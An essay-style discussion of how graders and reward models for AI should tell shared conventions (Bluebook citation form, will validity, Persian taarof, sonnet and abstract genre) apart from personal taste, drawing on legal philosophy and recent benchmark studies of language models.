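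Hindriks's bribed referee officiates a game of scorer's discretion, where only her call makes something a goal. Ordinary football also requires the ball to cross the line. If a referee awards a goal when the ball stayed out, the goal stays on the record, but she was wrong to award it.

A grader's score can be final in the same way. Suppose an AI judge checks the citations in a model's letters, and its scores go straight into training as rewards. Nobody reviews the scores, and a lawyer who complains a month later can't undo their effect. But if the judge's task is to apply the *Bluebook*, it can still mark a correct citation as wrong.

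*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses three senses of "discretion" distinguished by Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin. An official may have discretion because applying a standard takes judgment, because nobody can review or reverse her decision, or because no standard set by the relevant authority binds her. Dworkin calls only the last of these "strong". If a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to judge who they are, and he can get it wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to pick any five he likes, he has strong discretion. Similarly, a rater who has to check legal citations is bound by the manual even if nobody checks her work. If she only has to say which of two letters she prefers, she has strong discretion, so she can be careless but has no standard of form to misapply.

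Training responds only to the judge's scores. If the judge makes occasional random mistakes, correct citations will still earn more on average. If it always passes citations that leave out the year, the model gets no extra reward for including it and may learn to leave it out. As far as rewards go, the model is playing scorer's discretion. But lawyers have not accepted the judge's scores as their standard, so citations without the year will still be wrong when somebody files them in court.

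### Who can be wrong, and about what

An individual rater can be wrong, through carelessness or because she doesn't know the rule. An official can be wrong in any clear case, even when her ruling is final. Most of a community can also be wrong about a case, as the forged bill shows. Suppose a brief gives the wrong starting page for a well-known decision, and lawyers copy it from one another until nearly every brief that cites the decision has the same mistake. Those citations are all wrong, because the rule the lawyers accept makes the page in the official report the correct one. A panel of lawyers grading from memory might well unanimously mark the wrong page as correct.

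A whole community can fail to know who its king is. In *Social Entities*, Thomasson retells an example in which people accept that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is their king. A foreigner passing by pulls it out and leaves, which makes him their rightful king without any of them knowing it.

Thomasson thinks communities do have some protection against error about their institutions. If people have made a particular river their boundary by accepting it as one, they can't be ignorant of it, because it wouldn't be a boundary without their acceptance. If they have instead accepted a general rule, as with the sword, they can be ignorant of individual cases but not of everything. A society couldn't have money, for example, if its members accepted neither particular objects as money nor any rule about what counts as money. This protection doesn't extend to natural facts, so everyone could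 be wrong about what gold is made of.

Outsiders have no such protection and must investigate what a community accepts, as a historian or anthropologist would. A rater who isn't a lawyer is in this position when she grades a legal brief. Members can still be mistaken about why their institutions have authority. In Thomasson's example, a people believe that God appointed their king, when he is king only because they accept him.

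The protection is also weaker than it looks when the accepted rule refers to a text. If lawyers accept that the proper form is whatever the manual prescribes, all of them could misremember what it prescribes about a comma. They would then be wrong, and any of them could find out by opening the book. But suppose they kept making the mistake for years and corrected colleagues who followed the printed rule, even after somebody showed them the page. At some point, which need not have an exact date, the rule they accepted would no longer be the printed one, much as Hart's players can end up playing a different game.

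The protection disappears entirely for social facts that nobody set up. A recession depends on people accepting things as money and as sales, but nobody has to accept anything as a recession. It is a by-product of many separate transactions, and it can happen in a society that has no word for it. Politicians can't end a recession by refusing to believe in it, even if everybody joins them. Thomasson puts racism and gender bias in hiring in the same group. Each hiring depends on accepted rules about what counts as hiring someone, but there may be a pattern across thousands of hirings that nobody intended or noticed.

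Some patterns in legal citation may be only habits. Suppose lawyers tend to overlook the decisions of one regional court just because their colleagues do. An AI-written brief that cites that court departs from common practice but breaks no rule, so a grader who marks it down for the citation has mistaken a habit for a standard. On Hart's account of acceptance, a rule exists among judges only if they generally comply with it and most of them treat departures as wrong. By that test, if no lawyer would object to a citation of the neglected court, there is no rule against it.

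Epstein's work raises doubt about Thomasson's guarantee, which assumes that a rule is in force because people accept it or accept particular cases. He thinks many kinds of fact could anchor a rule, from explicit agreement to mere regularities in behaviour. Searle's rule for dollars covers only paper bills, and most dollars aren't paper. Economists disagree even about the basic functions of modern money, so the public probably doesn't collectively accept the correct rule for it. Epstein also cites a study of an American high school by Bearman and colleagues, who found taboos about the choice of sexual partners that the students had never conceptualized.

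Thomasson could reply that people can accept a rule without being able to state it, and that some of these patterns are by-products rather than rules. That seems fair, but it makes the protection less useful to a grader. If people can misdescribe a rule they follow, a developer will learn more by showing lawyers two citations and asking which they would correct than by asking them to state the rule.

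### When judges disagree about the criteria

In the cases so far, officials agreed about how to identify the law, even if they sometimes applied their criteria badly. Dworkin (1972), in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, argues that in complex legal systems they often don't agree. He starts from Hart's account of what it takes for a group to have a rule. If the men in a congregation take off their hats before they enter church, cite "the rule" when asked why, and criticise anyone who forgets, then according to Hart their behaviour creates a rule and gives them a duty to follow it. On the same account, judges have a duty to apply statutes because they regularly apply them, justify this by a rule, and censure colleagues who don't.

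But suppose half the churchgoers say that the rule applies to baby boys in bonnets, and half say that it doesn't. Dworkin argues that Hart can't call the rule uncertain here, because Hart thinks rules consist of what people do and say, and everyone knows what the others do and say. On Hart's account, the group has no social rule about babies. Yet each side claims that the existing rule already settles the matter, so they can't be talking about the social rule that Hart describes.

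Hart's defenders could say that the group accepts a form of words, "men must take off their hats in church", and disagrees only about whether "men" includes babies. Dworkin replies that the wording is accidental. If people usually said that only women may cover their heads in church, the practice would be the same, but they would describe their disagreement differently. Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, revises Hart in another way, by dropping the requirement that people actually behave as the rule demands. He says that a society has a rule when its members accept that some action ought to be performed, whatever they believe about the matter. This doesn't help with the case of babies' bonnets, since the churchgoers are as divided in what they accept as in what they do.

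The same problem arises for judges. A judge might think that recent precedents deserve more weight than old ones, while her colleagues disagree. No shared practice can settle this, so she has to argue about what precedent is for, which involves political morality. Dworkin himself holds that a practice helps to justify a rule but isn't identical to it, and that the rule can be broader or narrower than the practice.

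Dworkin also points out that people can agree on a rule without treating their agreement as a reason for it. Churchgoers may think that men would have no duty to remove their hats if nobody else did, but that lying would be wrong even if most people lied. He calls the rule about hats conventional morality and the rule about lying concurrent morality. Graders need this distinction because unanimous approval isn't enough to show that a standard is a convention. Lawyers, for example, agree on the form of citations and also agree that nobody should misquote a judge, but most would presumably say that misquoting would still be wrong if it became common.

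Hart had already allowed for some disagreement about the rule of recognition. British judges accept that Parliament's enactments are law and that Parliament cannot protect its statutes from later repeal. It is less clear whether Parliament could require the engineers' union to consent to any bill on engineers' pay before it becomes law, and to any repeal of that requirement. On such a question, Hart says, "there is no answer—only answers", until a court chooses one and its decision is accepted. Though it may seem paradoxical, he thinks a court can settle the criteria on which its own authority depends, because they are in doubt only at a few points and the court's authority to decide isn't one of them.

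Dworkin could answer, as he does about the bonnets, that judges who are divided on a point have no rule on it. Hart could agree and call this a gap in the law. They disagree about what judges do in the gap. Hart thinks they make new law, even if they prefer to present it as a discovery, while Dworkin thinks they are trying to work out what the law already requires. Dworkin's view fits better with how judges write, since they rarely admit to inventing the answer, but this is weak evidence if Hart is right that they have a reason to disguise the invention.

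In later work, Dworkin also argued that positivists, who hold that what the law is depends on social facts, fear that if lawyers disagreed about the criteria of law, they would mean different things by the word "law" and talk past each other. Hart replied in a *Postscript* to the 1994 edition of his book. He wrote that he had never held this view, and that it confuses what a concept means with the criteria for applying it. People can mean the same thing by "justice" and still disagree about which arrangements are just. He added that a rule of recognition can include moral principles among its tests, as in the United States. Hart's reply answers the charge about meaning, but it doesn't resolve the example of the bonnets, since people who share a concept don't necessarily share a rule.

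In a more practical defence, Kramer argues that officials can disagree about details and still follow a single rule of recognition, because the rule requires lower officials to treat the rulings of higher ones as binding. A trial judge who would weigh precedents differently from the appeal court still follows its rulings and criticises colleagues who don't. This explains how a legal system can function despite a good deal of disagreement, though the requirement can't settle a disagreement among the highest judges.

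Researchers can investigate how much officials agree. *HLA Hart's Secondary Rules* reports a small pilot study of whether officials share one view of the rules for identifying, changing and applying law. The results suggest that the answer "might eventually turn out to be 'no'". A pilot study can't refute Hart, especially since Kramer would expect officials to differ over details. But theorists on both sides have mostly assumed an answer without asking officials.

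Dworkin grants that Hart's theory may work for some games, in which the players accept that a controversial duty is no duty. Citation form resembles these games. If two editors disagree about a comma that the manual does not cover, neither has much reason to insist that hers was correct all along, and a grader should accept both. But when lawyers disagree about whether an old precedent still binds a court, each side thinks the other is mistaken. A grader who treats the majority view as the answer key will mark down briefs that argue well for the minority view, including some that a court would later accept.

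## What a grader checks in citation formats, legal validity, etiquette and genre

Standards for citation, legal validity and etiquette all rest on acceptance, but graders have to look for them in different places. They can usually look up the correct use of a comma in a legal citation in a book. They may have to weigh arguments to decide whether an old precedent still binds a court, and no book is authoritative on how a former clerk should greet a retiring judge.

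| | Who sets the standard | Where people can read it | What a checker compares | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation format | The editors of a manual, and the courts and journals that follow it | In the manual | The citation and the form the manual requires | In showing how a source supports a claim |
| Legal validity | Legislatures and courts | In statutes and rulings | The document, and how people made it, with the legal requirements | In applying words with unclear edges |
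| Etiquette | The people who deal with one another | Only in descriptions that bind nobody | A reply and what members would expect in that setting | In reading rank, closeness and sincerity |
| Genre | Writers, readers and sometimes editors | Partly, in handbooks and journals' instructions | The text and the features readers expect | In deciding whether a departure works |

### Citations and the manual

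The *Bluebook* has one set of rules for court documents, in its "Bluepages", and another for law-review articles, in its "Whitepages". The 2026 version of Dahl and Martínez's study has 2,058 test questions, split almost evenly between the two sets of rules. In 914 questions, a model receives complete and true information about a source and has to write the whole citation. In the other 1,144, it only has to supply a missing piece, such as a court's abbreviation.

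A typical question describes a case named "Susette Kelo, et al., Petitioners v. City of New London, et al.", which the Supreme Court decided in 2005 and which begins on page 469 of volume 545 of the United States Reports. The correct citation is *Kelo v. City of New London*, 545 U.S. 469 (2005). The writer has to drop Kelo's first name, both uses of "et al." and the word "Petitioners", shorten "United States Reports" to "U.S.", and leave out the name of the court, because "U.S." already identifies it. The grader compares the citation with the answer key character by character, ignoring trivial differences such as curly and straight quotation marks, but one wrong letter or missing italic makes the whole citation wrong.

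Dahl and Martínez tested six models, each the latest from its developer at the time. They used standard mode, in which a model answers without first generating intermediate reasoning. On the 914 whole-citation questions, the models' pooled accuracy was 42.6%, weighted by how often each kind of source appears in law-review footnotes. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 51.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, at 22.7%. The models got 57.7% of citations right for court documents but only 27.5% for law reviews. They did best at shortening a case citation they had been given (71.5%) and worst at citing statutes from electronic databases (6.6%). A correct citation of this last kind is "La. Child. Code Ann. art. 303 (Lexis+ through 2024 2d Extraordinary Sess.)".

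A medium amount of reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy slightly, from 42.2% in standard mode to 47.5%. Dahl and Martínez tested reasoning with only one model and one setting, so their results don't show how well the best model would do with as much reasoning as it can use.

Many of the errors in law-review citations were typographical. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol got 25.3% of them exactly right, but 64.5% when Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface, so more than half of the citations it failed were wrong only in their italics or small capitals. Other errors could mislead a court. One model wrote that a higher court had reversed a decision but left out the words "on other grounds", which wrongly suggests that the higher court rejected the point the lawyer was citing the decision to support. Exact matching gives no credit for a citation with either kind of error, although a judge would care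 far more about the missing words than about small capitals.

To test whether the models failed because they hadn't memorized the manual, Dahl and Martínez gave GPT-5.6 Sol the relevant pages of the *Bluebook* with each question, choosing the pages for it. Its accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.1%, so not having the rules to hand explains only some of the failures. Accuracy on citations to legislative documents rose from 32.6% to 79.1%, while accuracy on citations to electronic statutes stayed at 10.5%.

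Dahl and Martínez then split the task in two. A model identifies the kind of source the question describes and fills in a record with fields for the names, volume, page, court and year. An ordinary program that encodes the manual's rules then turns the record into a citation. With this pipeline, the six models' pooled accuracy rose from 42.6% to 75.0%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model on its own, reached 77.0%, well above what any model had achieved alone.

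When the records were filled in correctly, the program formatted every citation in the benchmark correctly. But Dahl and Martínez had audited the answer key and corrected some of the answers while developing the program, so its score of 98.2% on 228 new citations is better evidence that most of the *Bluebook* can be written as code.

American law reviews choose student editors partly through competitions in which applicants correct citations. In the summer of 2025, five leading law reviews gave a model the same exam as their applicants and graded it by the same rubric. Four used OpenAI's o3 and one used GPT-5, both now more than a year old. At four schools, the model scored below every successful applicant, and at the fifth it beat only one of them. Among all applicants, it came last of 119 at one school but 131st of 291 at another. The exams also gave marks for correcting ordinary typos,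 which the model did comparatively well, so its rank probably overstates its knowledge of citation form.

The manual and expert practice can also differ. Dahl and Martínez corrected some of the *Harvard Law Review*'s footnotes for their answer key, even though it is one of the four journals that publish the *Bluebook*. Treating the manual as the authority seems right as long as an editor who noticed such a slip would fix it. When they rescored the models against the uncorrected key, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.53 percentage points. The choice between manual and practice would matter more for a key built from ordinary briefs, which nobody edits as carefully.

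Even in citation formatting, some questions need judgment, such as which signal to use. A signal is a word or phrase, like "see" or "cf.", that shows how a source bears on a claim. When the models had to fill in a missing signal, they matched the answer key only 36.4% of the time. But Dahl and Martínez note that human writers sometimes disagree about which signal to use, so some of the mismatches may have been defensible. A grader who wants to know whether a model follows the rules should score signals separately from punctuation.

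### A missing witness and an in-ground trampoline

Suppose a state requires two witnesses to sign a will, and a man dies leaving a will that only one witness signed. A checker reads the statute, counts the signatures and finds that the will does not meet the requirement. Even with two signatures, the checker might need more than the document, because many statutes also require the witnesses to have been present when the man signed or acknowledged the will, and someone may have to ask them whether they were.

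Some American states let a judge uphold a defective will if there is clear and convincing evidence that the dead person meant it to be their will. In those states, a missing signature makes a will defective but not necessarily void. An AI model that counts the signatures and declares the will void has applied the signature requirement correctly but overlooked the judge's power to uphold the will.

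In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested a simplified version of this task. Each item contains a statement from a will, a condition and a law, and the model has to decide whether the law and the condition support the statement, refute it or are unrelated to it. There were 154 items from Idaho and 255 from Tennessee. Qwen-3.6 35B did best of the ten models, but on the Tennessee items it did worse than an older system that other researchers had trained specifically for the task. The condition is given, so the model doesn't have to establish what happened. A high score would show that a model can apply a rule to given facts, but not that it could discover a fact such as a witness having left the room.

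On a larger set of questions about contracts, the models had to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The best model, Gemma-4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 86.9% for a system trained on labelled contracts and 46.3% for always giving the most common answer. Baratov and colleagues chose models that can run on an office computer because government inspectors can't send confidential documents to an outside company. Larger models might do better. For most of the models, the probability they assigned to an answer didn't reliably indicate whether it was right, so an inspector could not have used it to decide which answers to check again.

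In some experiments, AI models have applied rules more consistently than human judges. The law professor Eric Posner described several in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In one, judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

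*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had conducted on 31 US federal judges. The judges had considered a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case, in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas sympathy had a marginal influence on the judges' decisions. That influence was a mistake if the judges' only task was to apply the rules. But Posner does not think judging is purely mechanical. He asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", and pointed out that they apply the law as rigidly as the AI did.

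Rules settle less when a case depends on a vague word. In his lecture, Posner mentioned an insurance dispute in which a federal appellate judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Counting can't answer that question. The installation involves digging up a garden, which suggests that it is landscaping, but people who hire a landscaper usually want plants and paths. The judge found the AI's answer helpful, although the case was decided on another issue.

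Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, oppose this use of AI. According to them, the argument for it is that language models supply empirical evidence of what legal words mean, and so leave less room for judges' own preferences. The argument has some force if the question is how people ordinarily use a word. But a judge still has to decide whether ordinary usage should settle the case, and which question to ask the model. "Is a trampoline landscaping?" and "Does landscaping include installing things in the ground?" might well get different answers.

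A rule's purpose can also conflict with its wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which an apartment owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule as worded but does not dirty the floor. People consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when deciding whether someone has broken it. In earlier studies, language models' verdicts on such cases correlated very highly with people's. But the cases were already on the open web when the models were trained, so the models may have learned some of the answers rather than how to reach them.

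People also disagree a good deal about how to fill a gap in a legal text. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compared individual answers with the crowd's average answer. The typical person missed the average by 21 to 23 points, while GPT-4.1 missed it by 19.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9. A grader who used the average as an answer key would find the typical person about as wrong as the models. For the trampoline question, it would make more sense to check whether an answer uses the policy's words, considers the arguments on both sides and reaches a conclusion a court could accept, so two answers with opposite conclusions could both pass.

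### Persian politeness

A taxi driver in Iran may tell his passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." Most Iranians would recognise the offer as *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying, but a foreigner might thank the driver and get out. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of how well language models handle such exchanges.

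The test has 450 role-play scenarios. Each gives the setting, the two people's roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model has to reply. An Iranian would expect taarof in about 70% of the scenarios and find it out of place in the rest. If a boss gets up to pour himself coffee and offers some to an employee, the employee should decline at first. But if the employee has brought a traditional tea from his own culture to a meeting and offers the boss some, the boss should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful. A model that always refused the first offer would therefore get scenarios like the second one wrong.

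Gohari Sadr and colleagues took the expected replies from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers with relevant training reviewed the scenarios. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's reply met the written expectation, so it did not have to decide what good manners required. The researchers also judged 50 of the replies by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 94%.

Where taarof was expected, the five models gave a suitable reply in 34% to 42% of scenarios. Eleven native Persian speakers, who answered a sample of 30 scenarios, scored 81.8% on those that called for taarof. Heritage speakers scored 60.0%, and non-Iranians scored 42.3%, about the same as the best model. Where taarof was out of place, the models scored 76% to 93%. The results show that a model could be fluent and still miss a convention that most Iranians know, but all five models date from 2024, so the results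 give little evidence of how large the gap is today.

The models seem to have learned more about Persian etiquette than their English replies showed. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, without adding any information about etiquette, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. A plausible explanation is that Persian prompts lead models to draw on patterns in Persian text, in which people refuse offers and play down compliments more often. If so, an English prompt that mentions Iran may still produce replies that follow the manners common in English text.

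The researchers also narrowed the gap by training a small Llama 3 model on pairs of replies, one suitable and one not. On scenarios held back from training, its score where taarof was expected rose from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. But GPT-4 had written some of the training pairs and was also the judge, so part of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's standard for good taarof. A panel of Iranians would be a better test.

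A general test of politeness would have missed the problem, because "Thank you so much!" is polite in English but is the wrong answer to the taxi driver. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations in situations that called for taarof.

The native speakers' own replies failed to match the expected one in almost a fifth of the scenarios that called for taarof. A footnote that conflicts with the *Bluebook* is wrong, but Iranians have not given any book that authority over taarof, so the mistake could be in the answer key. If most native speakers answered a scenario in the same unexpected way, that would be a good reason to change the key. If they each missed different scenarios, they might have been careless, or they might have learned somewhat different manners from their families. To find out which, a researcher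 would need to see the answers for each scenario and talk to the people who gave them.

### Sonnets, abstracts and legal answers

By convention, a sonnet has fourteen lines, which in English are often arranged in one of two ways. A Petrarchan sonnet has eight lines followed by six, usually with a shift in thought between them, while a Shakespearean sonnet has three groups of four lines and a closing couplet. A program can count the lines and check most of the rhymes, but it will have more trouble telling whether the thought shifts after the eighth line or a new sentence merely starts there.

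Gerard Manley Hopkins's "Pied Beauty" has only ten and a half lines, but Hopkins called it a "curtal", or shortened, sonnet. He kept the proportions of the Petrarchan form: the first part has six lines and the second has four and a half, the same ratio as eight to six. A grader that only counted lines would reject it as a sonnet. Readers who know the form can see how Hopkins shortened it, and many admire the poem partly for that.

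A grader still shouldn't forgive every sonnet of the wrong length. If the former clerk asks for a sonnet for Judge Alvarez and gets thirteen lines, the model most likely miscounted. The grader can check whether the missing line achieves something, such as breaking off the last thought. If it doesn't, she should mark it as a mistake. Even if it does, she has to consider what the clerk wanted, and someone who asks for a sonnet without saying more probably wants fourteen lines.

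Scientists read a research abstract to decide whether to read the paper, so they expect to find the question, the method and the main result. Many medical journals require headings for these parts, and an editor can send back an abstract that lacks one. Having these expected parts makes an abstract easier to grade than a sonnet. A grader can check that the abstract states the main result and that this result matches the paper, though the second check tests accuracy rather than convention.

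Scientists occasionally break this convention to good effect too. In 2011 the physicist Michael Berry and three colleagues published a paper whose title asked whether apparent faster-than-light neutrinos could be explained as a quantum weak measurement. The whole abstract was "Probably not." It's funny because other abstracts are longer, and it tells readers what they most want to know. If every physicist wrote two-word abstracts, the joke would be lost and abstracts would be much less useful. A model that concludes from this example that short abstracts are good has misunderstood why this one worked.

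Answers to legal problems are a genre as well, and researchers have tested AI models on them extensively. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes the usual pattern, which law students know as IRAC. The writer identifies the issue, states the rule, applies it to the facts and gives a conclusion. In one benchmark, a person with legal training manually graded how the models applied the rule, using a guide to common errors such as misstating it. An answer that gave only the conclusion might be legally correct, but it would not follow the form a legal reader expects.

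*Lexam* (2025) draws on 340 law exams from 116 courses. Its open questions come with reference answers and guidance on the approach a good answer should take, such as spotting the issue or recalling the rule. Models had particular difficulty with open questions that required several steps of structured reasoning. *LexRubric* (2026) uses more detailed criteria. Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 Chinese legal tasks, about 19 per task. Both evaluations measure how much of what experienced lawyers look for appears in an answer. A good answer requires both knowledge of the law and command of the genre.

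An AI judge adds some error of its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students checked 323 scores that an AI judge had given to legal answers. The judge came within one point of the human score 83% of the time and ranked the models almost as the humans did. But one point is a large margin on a scale of one to five, and the judge tended to mark more harshly than the humans. It would be a reasonable tool for comparing models but a poor one for grading an individual student's answer.

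Lists of criteria are also a poor way to recognise a successful departure, because whoever writes the list has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. A brief that opens with the client's story and reaches the legal issue only on the second page could lose marks for structure and still persuade the judge. A criterion for "originality" would not solve this, because it would reward thirteen-line sonnets along with "Pied Beauty". The grader has to read the whole text and judge what the departure does for it, and competent readers will sometimes disagree.

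### Hard to follow and easy to check

Models that apply choice-of-law rules without error and do well on bar exams still get most *Bluebook* citations wrong. Dahl and Martínez point out that the bar results rest mainly on multiple-choice questions, in which a model only has to recognise the right answer. To produce a citation, a model has to write it from scratch and get every part right. Suppose a citation involves 20 separate choices and a model makes each of them correctly 96% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get the whole citation right about 44% of the time (0.96^20), so a model could know the manual quite well and still get more than half of its citations wrong.

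Even when a model struggles to follow a written convention, its mistakes can be easy to find. Once somebody has prepared an answer key for citations, a program can check thousands of them in seconds, and two graders who use the same key will always agree. A developer could also use a formatting program like Dahl and Martínez's to turn any collection of correctly filled records into new exercises with answers, which could then supply rewards for training. For taarof, she would need Iranians to review the scenarios, and for poems she would need good readers.

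This holds only for the conventional part of a citation. Checking whether the case exists and supports the lawyer's claim can take much longer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) combines errors planted in excerpts from real appellate briefs with errors that language models made when summarising cases. GPT-5, using search tools and taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors. It scored only 55.0% on a measure that also penalises false alarms, which implies that it flagged more sound citations than faulty ones. When the error was a wrong page number within the right case, it found 52.8% of these errors. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the failures to poor access to court decisions and their page numbers, which are often available only in paid databases.

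They give an example of a citation that looks right and is not: *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). It has a name, a volume, pages, a court and a year, all in the usual order. A lawyer who turns to page 348 of that volume will find *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

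## How grading by convention differs from grading by taste

If two lawyers disagree about whether a citation follows the *Bluebook*, and the manual covers the point, one of them is wrong. Two readers can disagree about whether they like the sonnet for Judge Alvarez without either being wrong. A developer who collects both kinds of verdict gets a column of numbers either way, so she needs to know what the numbers measure before she decides what to do when they differ.

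### Two models of a rating

In a convention task, a rating has two parts:

rating = shared standard + rater's error.

In a taste task, it has only one:

rating = this person's own response.

Suppose lawyers generally think that "Hey Judge" deserves 2 out of 10 as the greeting of a formal letter. A rater who gives it 5 is off by 3. If she gives a sonnet 5, that is just how much she likes it, and there is no other score she should have given.

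Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out fuller versions of both models. When raters share a standard, the rating of item *j* is μ_j + ε, where μ_j is the true value and ε is the error. The error combines the difficulty of the item (an obscure citation signal may confuse everybody), the rater's lasting tendencies (she may always be too strict) and her passing lapses (she may be tired). When raters have their own standards, the true value for rater *i* becomes μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the lasting difference between how she sees the item and how people in general see it.

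People can still make mistakes in a taste task, such as clicking the wrong button or disliking a poem because they read it in a hurry. A hurried reader finds her mistake by rereading the poem. The fact that a hundred other people like it does not show that she was wrong.

She may also have no settled response to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. They suggest repeating a question later, with different wording or the options reordered. In their experiments on existing collections of ratings, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters were not necessarily right about harm, but a developer should worry if so many verdicts depend on people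 who contradict themselves.

The two models also call for different raters. Someone who knows how lawyers write to judges can grade the greeting even if she dislikes formality. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that raters can supply evidence of a community's views either by being good at detecting those views or by belonging to a representative sample of the community. For the sonnet, Judge Alvarez's friends may be useful raters if they can predict what she will like. If the model writes poems for thousands of users, the developer should sample those users and give a professor of poetry's rating no more weight than anyone else's.

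### What more raters can do

Suppose five raters independently judge whether a citation is in the correct form, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942.

So the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with eleven such raters it would be right 98.8% of the time. The gain depends on the raters making their mistakes independently. If all five learned the rule from the same faulty handout, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will do no better than one of them. The gain also depends on each rater being right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 31.7% of the time, so adding people who don't know the convention makes the verdict worse.

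Now suppose that 60% of users want a letter to close with a poem and 40% want it to close without one. A majority of five randomly chosen users will favour the more popular ending only 68.3% of the time. A poll of ten thousand will almost certainly identify that ending and will show the developer more precisely how many users dislike it, but the ending will still please only 60% of them.

She can do better by giving different users different endings. If the model correctly predicts each user's preference with probability *a*, it pleases a share *a* of users, so personalising beats the popular ending once *a* exceeds 0.6. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalised models using an example with the same split, where 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. The argument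 is convincing for choices like directness, or whether to explain a technical idea with a formula or an analogy.

But Gârbacea also counts politeness conventions among the preferences that a model should adapt to, and these differ from personal taste. A user who enjoys bluntness may ask for help replying to an Iranian host. A model that has learned his taste could write a reply that he likes but the host finds rude. The model should follow the conventions of the host's community instead of the user's taste.

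### What a single score loses

An answer that 80% of raters approve of scores 0.8 whether they are judging it by a convention or by taste. If it follows a convention that the other 20% get wrong, the developer should treat the answer as correct and perhaps retrain those raters. If the raters simply have different tastes, she should look for something else to offer the 20% who disapprove.

An average can hide even more, since an answer that everybody rates 5 out of 10 has the same average as one that half the raters give 10 and half give 0. Gârbacea similarly complains that reward models trained on pooled preferences can't distinguish agreement from an even split. Fixing this starts with keeping the individual ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) mentions that HelpSteer2, a public collection of ratings, at first included only the mean of five people's scores and later added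 the individual scores.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences also tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. But pooled training can still help. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a shared model that at first predicted users' choices no better than chance, because their opposite preferences cancelled out. After a little further training on one user's choices, it outperformed a model trained only on that user's group. It had apparently learned which difference between answers people cared about, and only needed to learn which way this user's preference went. When one group was larger, however, the shared model learned the majority's preference, and a little further training was not enough to correct this for users in the minority.

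*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a compromise between one score for everyone and a separate model for each person. The method trains a small set of reward functions, each representing a consistent point of view, that together reproduce the split in people's judgments.

Picking a single winner can mislead in convention tasks too, because a convention may allow several answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians rated answers to 107 prompts. Three of them saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one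 answer. Training towards a single winner would discard the other acceptable answers.

That 79% is close to what chance would produce. The raters accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows how much is lost by picking a single winner, but not that people who accepted the same answer shared a reason. Their written explanations are better evidence of that. Asking whether each answer is acceptable still seems wiser than asking for the best one, since a letter to a judge can properly open in more than one way.

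### Why agreement doesn't settle which kind of task it is

People can share a taste without having a convention, so the level of agreement doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Nearly everyone who asks an AI model for the time in Tokyo wants a short answer, but someone who would enjoy three paragraphs on time zones isn't making a mistake.

Conventions can also divide people. Americans read 7/10/2026 as July 10, and the British read it as 7 October. A panel with equal numbers of each would split evenly over the date, although every member had applied a convention correctly. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) accounts for such splits with a version of cultural consensus theory, a statistical method for estimating shared answers without an answer key. In this version, each person's response is her own group's consensus plus her error,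 and different groups can have incompatible answers. An American who reads the date as 7 October has made an error relative to her group, even though half the panel agrees with her.

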